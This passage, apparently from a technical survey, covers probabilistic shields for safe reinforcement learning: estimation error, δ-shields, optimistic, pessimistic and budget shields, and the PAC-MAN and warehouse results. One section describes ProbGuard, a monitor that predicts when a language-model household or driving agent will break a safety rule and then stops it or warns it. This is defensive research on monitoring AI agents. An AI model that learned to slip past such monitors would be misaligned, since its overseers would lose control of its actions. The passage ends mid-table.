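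A move that never occurs in the data gets probability zero. In the table, the fork-lift never drove east while the avatar was near and to the south. If the true probability of that move is 0.05, it has a 13% chance of never appearing in 40 observations (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13). The computed risk then leaves out the danger of meeting the fork-lift in the eastern corridor. If the corridor has no other dangers and every other route has a computed risk of 0.01, a δ-shield with any δ above zero blocks the other routes and forces the avatar into the corridor.

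A common remedy, Laplace smoothing, adds 1 to every count. The last row of the table then gives probabilities of 5/43, 1/43 and 37/43, or about 0.12, 0.02 and 0.86. The eastern exit now has a positive estimated probability, although 0.02 is still below the true 0.05. Jansen and colleagues mention another option, the softmax function, which also gives every exit a positive probability and has a setting that controls how strongly it favors frequent moves. The effect of Laplace smoothing fades as data accumulate, but softmax can distort the probabilities however much data there is.

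### How errors grow with the horizon

Small errors in the learned probabilities of each move can add up to a large error in the risk. The total variation distance between the true and learned distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is also the most that the probability of any set of outcomes can differ under the two distributions. If the fork-lift's true probabilities are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85, and the learned ones are 0.10, 0 and 0.90, the distance is 0.05.

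Let x(s, h) be the lowest risk from state s within h steps in the true fragment, and let y(s, h) be the corresponding risk in the learned fragment. If the learned next-state distribution is within a distance ε of the true one for every state and action, then x(s, h) and y(s, h) differ by at most hε.

With no steps left, both are 1 in a bad state and 0 otherwise, so the difference is zero. Now assume that the claim holds for h − 1 steps, and compare the risk of an action a in the two models:

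- **Later steps.** Replacing x(s′, h − 1) by y(s′, h − 1) changes the risk of each next state s′ by at most (h − 1)ε, so the average also changes by at most (h − 1)ε.
- **The next step.** Replacing the true probabilities by the learned ones changes the average by at most ε, because all the values being averaged lie between 0 and 1.

Together, these changes come to at most hε for every action. The lowest risk over all actions therefore also changes by at most hε.

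With ε = 0.01 and h = 10, the computed risk can be wrong by up to 0.1. The error can come close to this bound. If the avatar faces an unavoidable risk of 0.01 at every step and the learned model omits it, the true ten-step risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096, but the computed risk is zero. If four adversaries move in every round and the learned model of each has an error of 0.01, ten rounds contain 40 random moves, so the bound rises to 0.4.

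At a junction with three exits, estimating every probability to within 0.05 also keeps the total variation distance within 0.05, because the errors must add up to zero. Over ten moves by one adversary, the bound is 0.5, which is too loose to be useful. Reducing ε to 0.01 takes 25 times as many observations, about 26,500 for each situation. The actual error is often much smaller than the bound, because a mistake about a fork-lift that cannot reach the avatar has no effect. But ε includes zone error, so the designer cannot calculate ε from the number of observations alone.

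An error of 0.1 is larger than many risks that a shield compares. The drone shields of Könighofer and colleagues, for example, used limits of 0.03 and 0.05. Much smaller errors can change which actions a δ-shield allows. If the safest action has a risk of 0.02 and another has a risk of 0.05, a shield with δ = 0.5 blocks the riskier one, because half of 0.05 is more than 0.02. If the model overstates the safest action's risk by 0.01, the shield allows both.

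### Intervals instead of single estimates

A shield can allow for sampling error by assuming the worst probabilities consistent with the data. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do this for an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded runs. They use Hoeffding's inequality to put an interval around each estimated probability, wide enough that all the intervals together should contain the true values with 90% confidence. The model checker computes each action's worst-case risk within these intervals, and the shield blocks actions for which this risk is above a fixed limit.

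If only the three probabilities in the last row of the fork-lift table had to be estimated, 40 observations would give a margin of 0.23. The shield would then have to allow for a probability of up to 0.23 that the fork-lift drives east, instead of zero. The designer has to supply a graph of all possible moves, so a move missing from the data still counts as possible.

The claimed confidence does not strictly hold when data are scarce. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the observed frequency, but Galesloot and colleagues centre the intervals on an estimate that includes imaginary observations of every move. With nine per exit, the estimate for driving south falls from 36/40 = 0.90 to 45/67 ≈ 0.67. The interval then ends just below 0.90, so it excludes a true probability of 0.95, which fits the data well.

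They tested the method on four benchmarks, running each experiment 1,000 times. The largest was a simplified PAC-MAN game with 118,000 states, where the agent has to cross a 7-by-7 maze while two ghosts move at random. For every amount of data tested, the worst 1% of shielded runs had a better average result than all the unshielded runs together. Part of this advantage may come from extra information, since the shield was given the graph of possible moves and a list of unsafe states.

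On another benchmark, a frozen lake with holes in the ice, shielded agents with little data avoided the holes but did not reach the goal. Galesloot and colleagues note that sparse data lead to wide intervals and can make the shield too cautious. If no action meets the limit, the shield allows the actions that come closest to it, but then the guarantee no longer applies.

The method needs so much data because it estimates the outcomes of every action in every state separately. With four actions, the PAC-MAN benchmark has about 472,000 state-action pairs. Even if each pair had only two possible outcomes, estimating all the probabilities to within 0.05 with 90% confidence would take about 3,350 observations per pair, or 1.6 billion in total. A histogram with zones combines observations from the whole map and needs only a tiny fraction of this data, but intervals around the zone averages would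 not account for zone error.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also build their robust shield from sampled transitions, but estimate only the probabilities that affect safety. Variables that matter only for reward therefore do not increase the amount of data needed. As the estimates improve, the shield restricts the agent less, and the agent's reward can approach the highest that is safely achievable.

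### Updating the model during training

If there are no recorded runs, the agent has to collect the data itself. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) used all the runs so far to build a new shield after every 1,000 training episodes. Their method does not require the graph of possible moves. It first reduces each run to what matters for safety, which in their grid worlds was the type of ground under the agent and the directions of any adjacent pits.

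An algorithm then arranges the runs in a tree and merges two nodes if a statistical test finds no significant difference in what happens after them. The algorithm can keep apart two situations that look the same at first, once the data show that they differ, whereas in a histogram with zones the designer decides which situations to merge. With few runs, the test can miss a real difference.

During training, the shield treats an untried action as harmless, because otherwise the agent could not explore. The agent therefore has to fall into some pits before the shield can help it avoid them. The final shield treats an untried action as unsafe.

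Tappler and colleagues tested the method on 24 slippery grid worlds and repeated each experiment 30 times. The shield helped considerably on the larger "zigzag" maps, where the direct route runs past pits. On one of these, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, while unshielded agents needed about twice as many. On the two largest, the unshielded agents did not reach the goal reliably even after 30,000 episodes. But on maps with slippery shortcuts, the shield made almost no difference to rewards or accidents, because the agents found safe paths without it. None of the maps had moving adversaries.

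In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) combine regular updates with intervals. They assume that the designer knows which moves are possible but not how likely they are. A cautious shield blocks unexplored actions because their intervals are wide, so the agent never collects the data that would narrow them. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of training moves that it chooses at random. In two of their five test environments, agents that always had to obey the shield failed to find better routes.

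The benefit was largest in a task where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well and must not fall in. Without a shield, the final policy had a 99.2% chance of an unsafe episode. With the adaptive shield, the chance was 3.9%, close to the 4.5% with a shield computed from the true probabilities.

The aircraft task was the only one with a moving adversary, a second aircraft that changes altitude at random. Its estimates improved most slowly because learning the other aircraft's behaviour took more data than learning about fixed obstacles. Assuming the worst case did not always make the agent safer. A familiar route can look safer than an unexplored one because its intervals are narrower, so the shield may keep the agent on the familiar route even when the unexplored one is better.

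More frequent updates had mixed effects on the probability that the final policy produces an unsafe episode:

| Episodes between updates | aircraft | predator | gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.9% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 7.0% | 4.0% | 8.2% |

In the predator task, the agent has to get past a stationary predator without slipping towards it. In the gravity task, the most frequent updates prevented all accidents but reduced the average reward to −2.3, compared with 12.9 when updates were 2,000 episodes apart.

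Brorholt and colleagues also measured the average total variation distance between the learned and true probabilities. This distance fell most at the first update and changed little afterwards, because the agent rarely visited the states that were still uncertain. A small average is not enough for the hε bound, since one badly estimated state within reach can hide a serious danger.

### Predicting what a language-model agent will do

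A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions such as using a software tool or directing a household robot. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) counts transitions between a few abstract states to estimate how likely such an agent is to break a safety rule.

Their model predicts the agent's own behaviour instead of an adversary's. It is a chain of random events without choices, so it gives the probability that the agent stays safe if it keeps behaving as it did in the recorded runs, not if it makes the safest choices from then on.

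In one example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The model tracks only whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed, which gives at most eight states. It leaves out the user's instructions, the recipe and the agent's plan. When the stove was off and the agent was in the kitchen, the stove was on at the next step in 31 of 184 cases, or about 17%. Wang and colleagues use Laplace smoothing for transitions missing from the data, except those the designer has ruled out as impossible.

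They tested the method on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, and recorded 30 runs per task to build each model. Whenever the predicted probability of staying safe fell below a threshold, the monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt:

| Monitor | unsafe runs | completed tasks | unsafe share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40.6% | 59.4% | 41% |
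| stop below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 37% |
| stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 34% |
| stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 20% |
| stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 20% |
| warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 23% |

Any monitor that stops most runs will reduce the number of unsafe ones. The last column, calculated from the other two, accounts for this if no run counts as both unsafe and completed. Stopping runs at random would leave the unsafe share at about 41%, so a fall to 20% suggests that the three facts help predict violations. Warnings preserved far more completed tasks than stopping runs at the same threshold. However, warnings also change the agent's behaviour, and the model was built from runs without them.

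Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on seven driving scenarios with Apollo, self-driving software that does not use a language model. The monitor warned before every violation. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms in the safe test runs, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation. The longest warning time, 38.7 seconds, required a threshold of 0.7, at which the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe run, so an alarm at that threshold did not distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones.

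Thirty runs are too few for a formal guarantee. Wang and colleagues calculate that an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence requires between 185 and 1,016 runs for the driving models, and between 530 and about 100,000 for the household models. They also note that this guarantee covers only sampling error, not error from a poor choice of abstract states. For example, an agent that has left the kitchen to fetch salt is in the same abstract state as one that has left to clean the garage, although the one fetching salt is much more likely to be back within ten minutes.

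## What the computed risks guarantee for the learning agent

Even if the shield has the exact risk of every action, the whole run may not be safe. Each risk is computed as if the agent will make the safest choices afterwards, and a learning agent usually won't.

### How a δ-shield decides

The δ-shield of Jansen and colleagues allows an action only if δ times its risk is at most the lowest risk available in that state. The designer picks δ between 0 and 1. For example, with δ = 0.5 and a lowest risk of 0.02:

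| Action | risk | half the risk | decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.02 | 0.01 | allowed |
| straight on | 0.03 | 0.015 | allowed |
| right | 0.40 | 0.20 | blocked |

The shield always allows the safest action, because multiplying that action's risk by δ cannot increase it. The agent therefore always has at least one action available. With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0, it allows every action.

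The shield stores the risks themselves, so the designer can change δ during training without running the model checker again. When the agent stops making progress, Jansen and colleagues lower δ slightly, which allows more actions, and restore it once the agent's results improve.

Because the comparison is relative, the shield can allow very dangerous actions and block much safer ones. With δ = 0.5, it allows an action with a risk of 0.90 if the lowest risk is 0.45, but blocks one with a risk of 0.003 if the lowest is 0.001.

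The value of δ hardly matters when the lowest risk is zero or one. At zero, any positive δ blocks every riskier action, even if its risk is only one in a billion. At one, the shield allows every action. A lowest risk of zero is common in practice. In all the benchmarks of Heck and colleagues, some policy avoids the bad states with certainty, so the δ-shield allowed no risky choices, whatever the value of δ.

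Suppose the designer limits the probability of a collision over the whole run to 0.2. If the safest first action has a risk of 0.2 and another has a risk of 0.3, a shield with δ = 0.5 allows both, although the second exceeds the limit however cautiously the agent acts later. The shield can also be too strict. If the lowest risk is zero and the worst possible behaviour has a risk of only 0.05, every policy is within the limit, but the shield still blocks every action with a nonzero risk. Heck and colleagues prove that, for any δ and any limit strictly between 0 and 1, each of these failures occurs in some model.

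### How allowed risks add up

Heck and colleagues use a three-state example to show how permitted risks can add up to more than the limit. It can be pictured as a fork-lift passing three crossings. At each of the first two, it can wait until the way is clear, which carries no risk, or cut across and collide with probability 0.1. At the last crossing, it has no choice and collides with probability 0.1.

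| First crossing | Second crossing | probability of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| wait | wait | 0.100 |
| cut across | wait | 0.190 |
| wait | cut across | 0.190 |
| cut across | cut across | 0.271 |

At each of the two crossings, waiting has an action risk of 0.10 and cutting across has an action risk of 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows the fork-lift to cut across both times, because half of 0.19 is less than 0.10. A shield with a fixed limit of 0.2 per action also allows this. But a fork-lift that cuts across both times has a collision probability of 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which is above 0.2. The risks used at both crossings are correct, but those at the first are calculated for a fork-lift that waits at the second.

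Könighofer and colleagues give a similar example in which the agent chooses, at each of four steps, between a safe action and one with a risk of 0.1. If the limit for the whole run is also 0.1, the agent can take the risky action only once. A shield that only compares each action's risk with the limit allows it every time, so the total risk can reach 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34.

With a δ-shield, the risk can grow much faster. Suppose an aisle becomes more dangerous the further a fork-lift drives into it. Turning off at the entrance has a risk of 0.001, and each stretch driven doubles the risk of the safest remaining way out. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows every stretch, because driving on is never more than twice as risky as turning off. After nine stretches the lowest risk is 0.512, and after the tenth a collision is certain. A fixed limit of 0.1 per action would have stopped the fork-lift after six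 stretches, when the lowest risk was 0.064 and driving on would have raised it to 0.128.

The definition of the δ-shield implies only a weak bound on the total risk. Each allowed action multiplies the lowest achievable risk by at most 1/δ on average. After n decisions, the probability of having reached a bad state is therefore at most 1/δⁿ times the lowest achievable risk at the start. For δ = 0.5 and ten decisions, that factor is 1,024.

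A short horizon makes the problem worse. If the shield computes the risk over the next ten steps before every move, the result leaves out the risks the agent has already taken.

A limit on the probability of an accident in each episode also allows accidents to accumulate over training, unless the limit is zero. If the probability of a collision is 0.01 in each of 300 episodes, the expected number of collisions is three, and the probability of at least one is about 95%.

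### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

A deterministic shield prevents every violation and never interferes with a policy that is already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that for any probabilistic limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield can guarantee both.

The proof uses a five-state model. The following version has smaller risks but works the same way. A fork-lift goes to the north or south bay, with probability 0.5 each. In either bay it can reverse slowly, which is safe, or quickly, which causes a collision with probability 0.1. The limit on the collision probability over the whole run is 0.05.

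| Where the fork-lift reverses quickly | probability of a collision | within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| north bay only | 0.05 | yes |
| south bay only | 0.05 | yes |
| both bays | 0.10 | no |

Suppose the fork-lift is in the north bay and about to reverse quickly. If the shield blocks this, it interferes with the policy of reversing quickly only in the north bay, which is within the limit. If the shield allows it, it has to block quick reversing in the south bay to prevent the policy in the last row. But then it interferes with the policy of reversing quickly only in the south bay, which is also within the limit.

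The total risk depends on every course the run could have taken, but the shield observes only one. The current run doesn't show, for example, what the fork-lift would have done in the other bay. With a limit of zero, the shield doesn't need this information, because an action with any avoidable risk is unacceptable whatever the agent does elsewhere.

### Assuming the worst or the best about other choices

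Jansen and colleagues briefly describe a stricter variant of their shield. It computes the risk of each action assuming that the agent will make the most dangerous choice at every later step, and allows the action only if this worst-case risk is below a fixed limit. At the first of the three crossings, a shield with a limit of 0.2 blocks cutting across, which has a worst-case risk of 0.271, and allows waiting, which has a worst-case risk of 0.19. The fork-lift may then cut across at the second crossing, and its total risk is 0.19.

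They mention two drawbacks. First, the shield can leave the agent with no action at all. Suppose that an action leads to a crowded crossing with probability 0.3, and that every action there has a worst-case risk of 0.5. The first action's risk is 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.15, so the shield allows it. But if the agent reaches the crossing, the shield blocks every action. Second, the shield may restrict the agent too much. In PAC-MAN, for example, the most dangerous choice is to run straight at the nearest ghost, so almost any move near a ghost looks deadly.

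Heck and colleagues propose two shields that keep a running record of the agent's choices. If a shield rejects a choice, it substitutes one of the safest actions, so the agent can always act.

Their *optimistic shield* assumes that the agent makes the safest choices in all the situations that did not arise in this run. It charges the agent for each choice:

charge = (probability of getting to this point) × (risk of the choice − lowest risk available).

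The total of these charges may not exceed the limit minus the lowest risk at the start. At the three crossings, with a limit of 0.2, the fork-lift can spend 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1:

| Choice | probability of getting there | extra risk | charge | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cut across at the first crossing | 1 | 0.09 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| cut across at the second crossing | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.081 | 0.171 |

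The shield allows the fork-lift to cut across at the first crossing and makes it wait at the second, so the total risk is 0.19. The shield never interferes with a policy that is within the limit. But in the example with two bays, the charge for reversing quickly is 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.05 in either bay, and the shield allows it in both. The total risk is then 0.1, twice the limit. With ten equally likely bays and a risk of 0.5 for reversing quickly, each charge would still be 0.05, but the total risk would be 0.5, ten times the limit.

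The optimistic shield can also fail when the agent chooses at random. Suppose the fork-lift tosses a coin at the first crossing to decide whether to cut across. This halves the charge to 0.045. Whatever the result, cutting across at the second crossing adds at most another 0.045, so the total stays below 0.1 and the shield allows the fork-lift to cut across there. If it does so, the probability of a collision is 0.5 · 0.271 + 0.5 · 0.19 ≈ 0.23, which exceeds the limit of 0.2.

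The *pessimistic shield* assumes the most dangerous choices in the situations that did not arise. It starts from the highest possible risk, which is 0.271 for the three crossings, and subtracts the reduction from each choice that lowers it. The fork-lift must lower the risk by 0.071 to reach 0.2. Cutting across at the first crossing does not lower the risk, so the shield blocks it. Waiting lowers it by 0.271 − 0.19 = 0.081, which is enough, so the fork-lift may cut across at the second crossing.

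This shield always keeps the total risk within the limit, but it blocks quick reversing in both bays, because for each bay it also counts the risk of the fork-lift having reversed quickly in the other. In the experiments of Heck and colleagues, it allowed practically the same actions as a shield that permits only the safest ones. By contrast, on their larger drone model, the optimistic shield let a reward-seeking agent reach a bad state with probability 0.586, although the limit was 0.2.

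### Building a shield one choice at a time

Heck and colleagues also describe shields that never exceed the limit but learn which risks are worth allowing. Their method starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions and a log of the agent's preferred choices. Each log entry contains a choice and its *history*, which records the states so far, the actions taken, and the probability with which the agent chose each action.

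The method goes through the log in order. It adds each choice to the shield, computes the highest total risk that any agent could then reach, and keeps the choice only if that risk is within the limit. In the example with two bays, adding quick reversing in the north bay brings the highest risk to 0.05, so the method keeps it. Adding it in the south bay as well would bring the risk to 0.10, so the method rejects that choice. If the south bay had come first in the log, the method would have kept quick reversing there and rejected it in the north bay.

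As the log grows, the shield approaches one that Heck and colleagues call *saturated*, which means it cannot permit another policy without breaking the limit. A model usually has many saturated shields. For example, for any p between 0 and 1, one of them lets the fork-lift reverse quickly with probability at most p in the north bay and at most 1 − p in the south bay. A saturated shield is as close to full permissiveness as a safe shield can get, but it may not permit the policy that earns the most reward.

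An online version works without a log. It collects the agent's choices during each episode and adds them to the shield before the next one, so the shield blocks a risky choice the first time and may allow it later. Updating the shield during an episode would be unsafe, because the shield would then allow quick reversing in whichever bay the fork-lift happened to be in, north or south. The fork-lift's total risk would be 0.10.

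The updates also affect learning. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges behind a shield, as long as the shield's restrictions stay the same. This result does not directly cover a shield that changes after every episode, or an agent that cannot see the history that determines what the shield allows.

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a slippery corridor, two drone deliveries, and a power-management task in which the agent must serve as many requests as possible before a battery runs out. Because the ordinary δ-shield allowed no risky choices in these models, they also tested an additive version, which limits the difference between an action's risk and the lowest risk instead of their ratio. Each table entry gives the probability of reaching a bad state and, in brackets, the share of the agent's actions that the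 shield allowed. All rows are for a "greedy" agent, which they trained for reward without regard to safety.

| Task | limit | no shield | safest actions only | additive δ-shield | online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| power management | 0.01 | 0.479 | 0 (77%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.010 (79%) |
| corridor | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0 (2%) | 0.125 (74%) | 0.125 (94%) |
| smaller drone task | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0 (21%) | 0.240 (100%) | 0.160 (54%) |
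| larger drone task | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0 (16%) | 0.139 (92%) | 0.197 (73%) |

In the power-management task, the additive δ-shield blocked nothing and left the probability of a violation at 0.479, nearly 50 times the limit. The online shield held it to 0.010 but allowed only two percentage points more of the agent's actions than a shield that permits only the safest ones. In the corridor, the agent was within the limit even without a shield, and the online shield interfered far less than the alternatives. In the larger drone task, a δ-shield stayed within the limit and allowed more actions than the online shield, but nothing guaranteed this in advance. The figures for the online shield come from simulations, so they are slightly imprecise, while those for the other shields in the table come from model checking.

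The models were small, with 15 states for the corridor, 797 for the power-management task, 1,859 for the smaller drone task and about 87,000 for the larger one. PAC-MAN's safety-relevant fragment has 10¹² states, more than ten million times as many as the largest of these models. Computing time and memory were not a problem at this scale, since even the slowest shield answered about 700 queries per second and none needed more than 500 megabytes of additional memory. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of a run, and a choice that the shield has accepted after one history does not count as accepted after another.

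Heck and colleagues therefore also tried shields without memory, which use only the current state. These shields generalize more widely from what they have learned, and in the power-management task they allowed about as much as the shields with memory, and sometimes more. But on the larger drone task, the memoryless shield allowed the greedy agent only the safest actions. A shield without memory treats a fork-lift that has already cut across a crossing the same as one that has waited.

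### Giving the agent a risk budget

A single number can replace the history if the agent plans its own risks. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attach a risk budget to each state, which they call a safety level. The agent starts with the limit for the whole run as its budget. With each action, it also has to say what its budget will be in every state that might come next. The shield enforces two rules:

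- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current budget.
- No new budget may be lower than the lowest achievable risk in that state. For a bad state, the new budget is therefore 1.

The fork-lift starts the three crossings with a budget of 0.2. If it cuts across at the first crossing, it collides with probability 0.1 and reaches the second with probability 0.9. Its budget q there must satisfy 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · q ≤ 0.2, so q is at most about 0.11. Cutting across again would need a budget of 0.19, so the shield either makes the fork-lift wait or lets it cut across with a probability of at most about 12%. If the fork-lift waits at the first crossing, it keeps the full 0.2 and can cut across at the second.

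Induction on n shows that the probability of reaching a bad state within n steps never exceeds the budget. For n = 0, the probability is 0 in a safe state and 1 in a bad state, where the budget is also 1. If the claim holds for n steps, then the probability over n + 1 steps is at most the average of the next budgets, which the first rule keeps at or below the current budget. The second rule ensures that the agent can always continue.

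Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that their shield still permits the best safe policy, provided that it uses the exact lowest risks. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which covers shields that receive only the history and the current choice, and so have no information about how the agent would have behaved elsewhere. Hamel-De le Court's agent gives the shield more information. In the example with two bays, the fork-lift has to divide its budget of 0.05 before the bay is revealed. It can plan for 0.1 in the north bay and 0 in the south bay, or the reverse, or 0.05 in each, which lets it reverse quickly half the time in either bay.

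As with the later robust shields, upper bounds on the lowest risks are enough to keep the agent within the limit, though the agent collects less reward.

This shield makes learning harder because the agent has to learn how to distribute its budget as well as how to act. A designer also cannot simply place the shield in front of an agent that was trained without budgets. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that all the probabilities relevant to safety are known, which they describe as a strong assumption, though a common one for shields.

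The experiments covered six environments. Five had between 81 and 900 states, and the sixth was a PAC-MAN game with one ghost in a 15-by-19 maze, whose model has just over 100,000 states when the coins are left out. The risk limits ranged from 0.001 to 0.05 per episode. The shielded agents stayed within them throughout training and earned more reward than agents trained with two standard methods that treat safety as a constraint on average cost. The shielded agents learned much more slowly than unshielded ones on two maps with a bridge over lava, where the shortest route is dangerous and the agent has to find a safer one.

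This is a modest size compared with the PAC-MAN mazes of Jansen and colleagues, which had up to four ghosts. The method needs a valid bound on the lowest risk in every state the agent might reach. Short horizons and separate ghost models made the larger mazes manageable, but they do not provide such a bound.

### From the fragment back to the full task

All these guarantees hold in the model from which the designer computes the shield. If that model is only the safety-relevant fragment, the designer still needs a proof that they also hold in the full task. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write that their definitions carry over "straightforwardly" to a fragment, and rely on this for PAC-MAN, but their 2025 paper contains no separate proof. They give one for risk budgets in their later work on robust shields. Heck and colleagues leave the question for their own shields to future work, which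 they say will require careful treatment of the guarantees and of the relationship between the two models.

Such a proof has to start from an exact projection, but an exact projection does not ensure that the agent behaves the same way whichever tokens are active. The full history includes the tokens and the fragment's history does not, so the agent can make different choices after histories that the shield treats as the same.

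This difference should not affect safety, as long as the shield keeps the risk within the limit for every policy in the fragment. We can argue this by imagining that everything random about the tokens is settled before the run, for instance in a randomly drawn list of which packages will appear after which events. Because the tokens do not influence the movements, the fragment's probabilities are the same for every list. Once the list is fixed, the agent's choices depend only on the fragment's history, so the agent follows an ordinary policy of the fragment and the shield keeps its risk within the limit. Since this holds for every possible list, the average risk is also within the limit. This argument is a sketch rather than a published result. A full proof would have to construct the list for runs of any length and ensure that the shield changes only between episodes.

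A shield that is saturated in the fragment can still block safe policies in the full task, and the policies it blocks are often those that take risks only when there is something to gain. In the earlier example, a package appears behind a busy crossing half the time. An agent that crosses only when the package is there has an overall risk of 0.04, which is within the limit of 0.05, but the shield has to treat the risk as 0.08 and block the policy. An agent that instead tosses a coin to decide whether to cross has the same overall risk, but the shield can allow this because the history records that the agent chose to cross with probability 0.5.

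## What the PAC-MAN and warehouse experiments show

The definition of the δ-shield gives only a very weak bound on the total risk of a run, so its benefit has to be measured. Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on PAC-MAN and on a simulated warehouse. In both, the agent scored much higher during training with the shield than without it, but the shielded agent still had many accidents.

### The set-up

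Jansen and colleagues wrote the maps and the adversaries' behaviour models in PRISM's modelling language. The model checker Storm then computed the risks over a ten-step horizon on a four-core desktop computer.

PAC-MAN earns 10 points for each dot and loses 1 for each step. It gains 500 for eating the last dot and loses 500 if a ghost catches it, and either event ends the game. In the warehouse, the avatar earns 20 points for loading a package and 20 for delivering it, and loses 1 for each step. It gains 500 for delivering the last package and loses 500 if it collides with another fork-lift, and either event ends the run.

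The agent uses Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action, and bases its estimates on a few features of the situation. In PAC-MAN, these features concern only the nearest dot and any ghosts that are very close. In the warehouse, they are whether the fork-lift is loaded, the distances to the next package and to the exit, and whether another vehicle is one or three steps away. Jansen and colleagues call these agents "basic reflex controllers".

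The agent also multiplies a reward by 0.8 for each step of delay, so a 500-point penalty ten steps away counts for only about 54 points.

Each agent trained for 300 episodes, and the results below describe this training phase.

### Results in the mazes

| Maze | ghosts | model-checking calls | seconds | score without shield | score with shield | win rate without | win rate with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
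| 9×7 | 1 | 5,912 | 584 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 17×6 | 2 | 5,841 | 1,072 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 17×10 | 3 | 51,732 | 3,681 | −220.79 | −40.52 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 27×25 | 4 | 269,426 | 19,941 | −129.25 | 339.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The computation was feasible. The largest maze took about five and a half hours on a single core, or 0.07 seconds per call. Calls for the smallest maze took 0.10 seconds each, so the total time grew because larger mazes needed more calls. The calls are independent, so four cores could finish the largest maze in about an hour and a half.

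The scores are harder to interpret because they combine safety with speed and the number of dots eaten. Since every game ends in a win or a capture, the win rates allow a rough separation. A win rate of w contributes 500w − 500(1 − w) points to the average score, and the rest comes from dots and time:

| Maze | captures in 300 games, without and with shield | gain in score | from winning more often | from dots and time |
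|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 288, 48 | 895 | 800 | 95 |
| 17×6 | 288, 180 | 450 | 360 | 90 |
| 17×10 | 297, 279 | 180 | 60 | 120 |
| 27×25 | about 300, about 300 | 469 | 0 | 469 |

The shield prevented five out of six captures in the smallest maze but practically none in the largest. Both win rates in the largest maze round to 0.00, so the ghosts caught PAC-MAN in at least 299 of 300 games with or without the shield. The shielded agent scored 469 points more there because it collected more before it was caught. That difference corresponds to about 47 more dots per game if the games lasted equally long, and more if the shielded games lasted longer.

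This is a real improvement for a game player, but an accident in every run would be unacceptable for a robot, however much work it did first.

The falling win rates don't prove that the shield works less well with more ghosts, because the larger mazes also take longer to clear. If PAC-MAN has a 0.995 probability of surviving each move, its probability of surviving 50 moves is 0.78, but for 500 moves it is 0.08. Captures per 1,000 moves would be a better measure of safety, but Jansen and colleagues do not report them.

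### Weakening the shield when progress stalls

A strict shield can keep PAC-MAN safe but prevent it from finishing the game. For example, PAC-MAN might circle in one corner because every route to the last dot passes a ghost. Jansen and colleagues' remedy is to lower δ until the agent makes progress again, which they call *iterative weakening*.

Suppose the safest action has a risk of 0.02 and the route to the dot has a risk of 0.045. The shield blocks the route with δ = 0.5, because 0.5 · 0.045 = 0.0225 is more than 0.02, but allows it with δ = 0.4, because 0.4 · 0.045 = 0.018 is less than 0.02.

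But if the safest action has no risk, lowering δ changes nothing until δ reaches zero, when the shield allows every action. With a ten-step horizon, zero risk should be common, since it only requires that no ghost can reach PAC-MAN within ten steps if PAC-MAN moves away.

An earlier version of the paper, *Shielded Decision-Making in MDPs* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018), used a rule without this problem. Its shield allowed an action if the probability of staying *safe* after taking it was at least δ times the highest such probability among the available actions. If the safest action has no risk, δ = 0.9 allows risks of up to 0.10, and lowering δ to 0.85 raises the limit to 0.15.

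The two rules can lead to different decisions. If δ = 0.9, the safest action has a risk of 0.02 and another has a risk of 0.10, the 2018 rule allows the riskier action because 0.90 is more than 0.9 · 0.98 = 0.882. The 2020 rule blocks it because 0.9 · 0.10 = 0.09 is more than 0.02. Yet the training scores for the two largest mazes are the same in both versions, so it is unclear which rule produced them.

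The 2020 paper also doesn't give the value of δ, the size of each reduction, or how often the shield was deliberately weakened, so some of the captures may have happened while the shield was more permissive.

### Shielding only the critical crossings

A shield can cover only some decisions. In 2018, Jansen and colleagues proposed skipping the model checking in states where a preliminary analysis shows that all actions are safe enough. In the warehouse experiment, they instead chose the critical places by hand and shielded only the two, four or eight crossings closest to the crowded exit.

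This saves a lot of computation. On a map with 50 crossings, the avatar and one other vehicle have 2,500 pairs of positions. If the shield covers eight crossings, it needs the risks for only 400 of them.

| Crossings shielded | average score | win rate | runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −186 | 0.16 | 84% |
| 2 | −27.6 | 0.31 | 69% |
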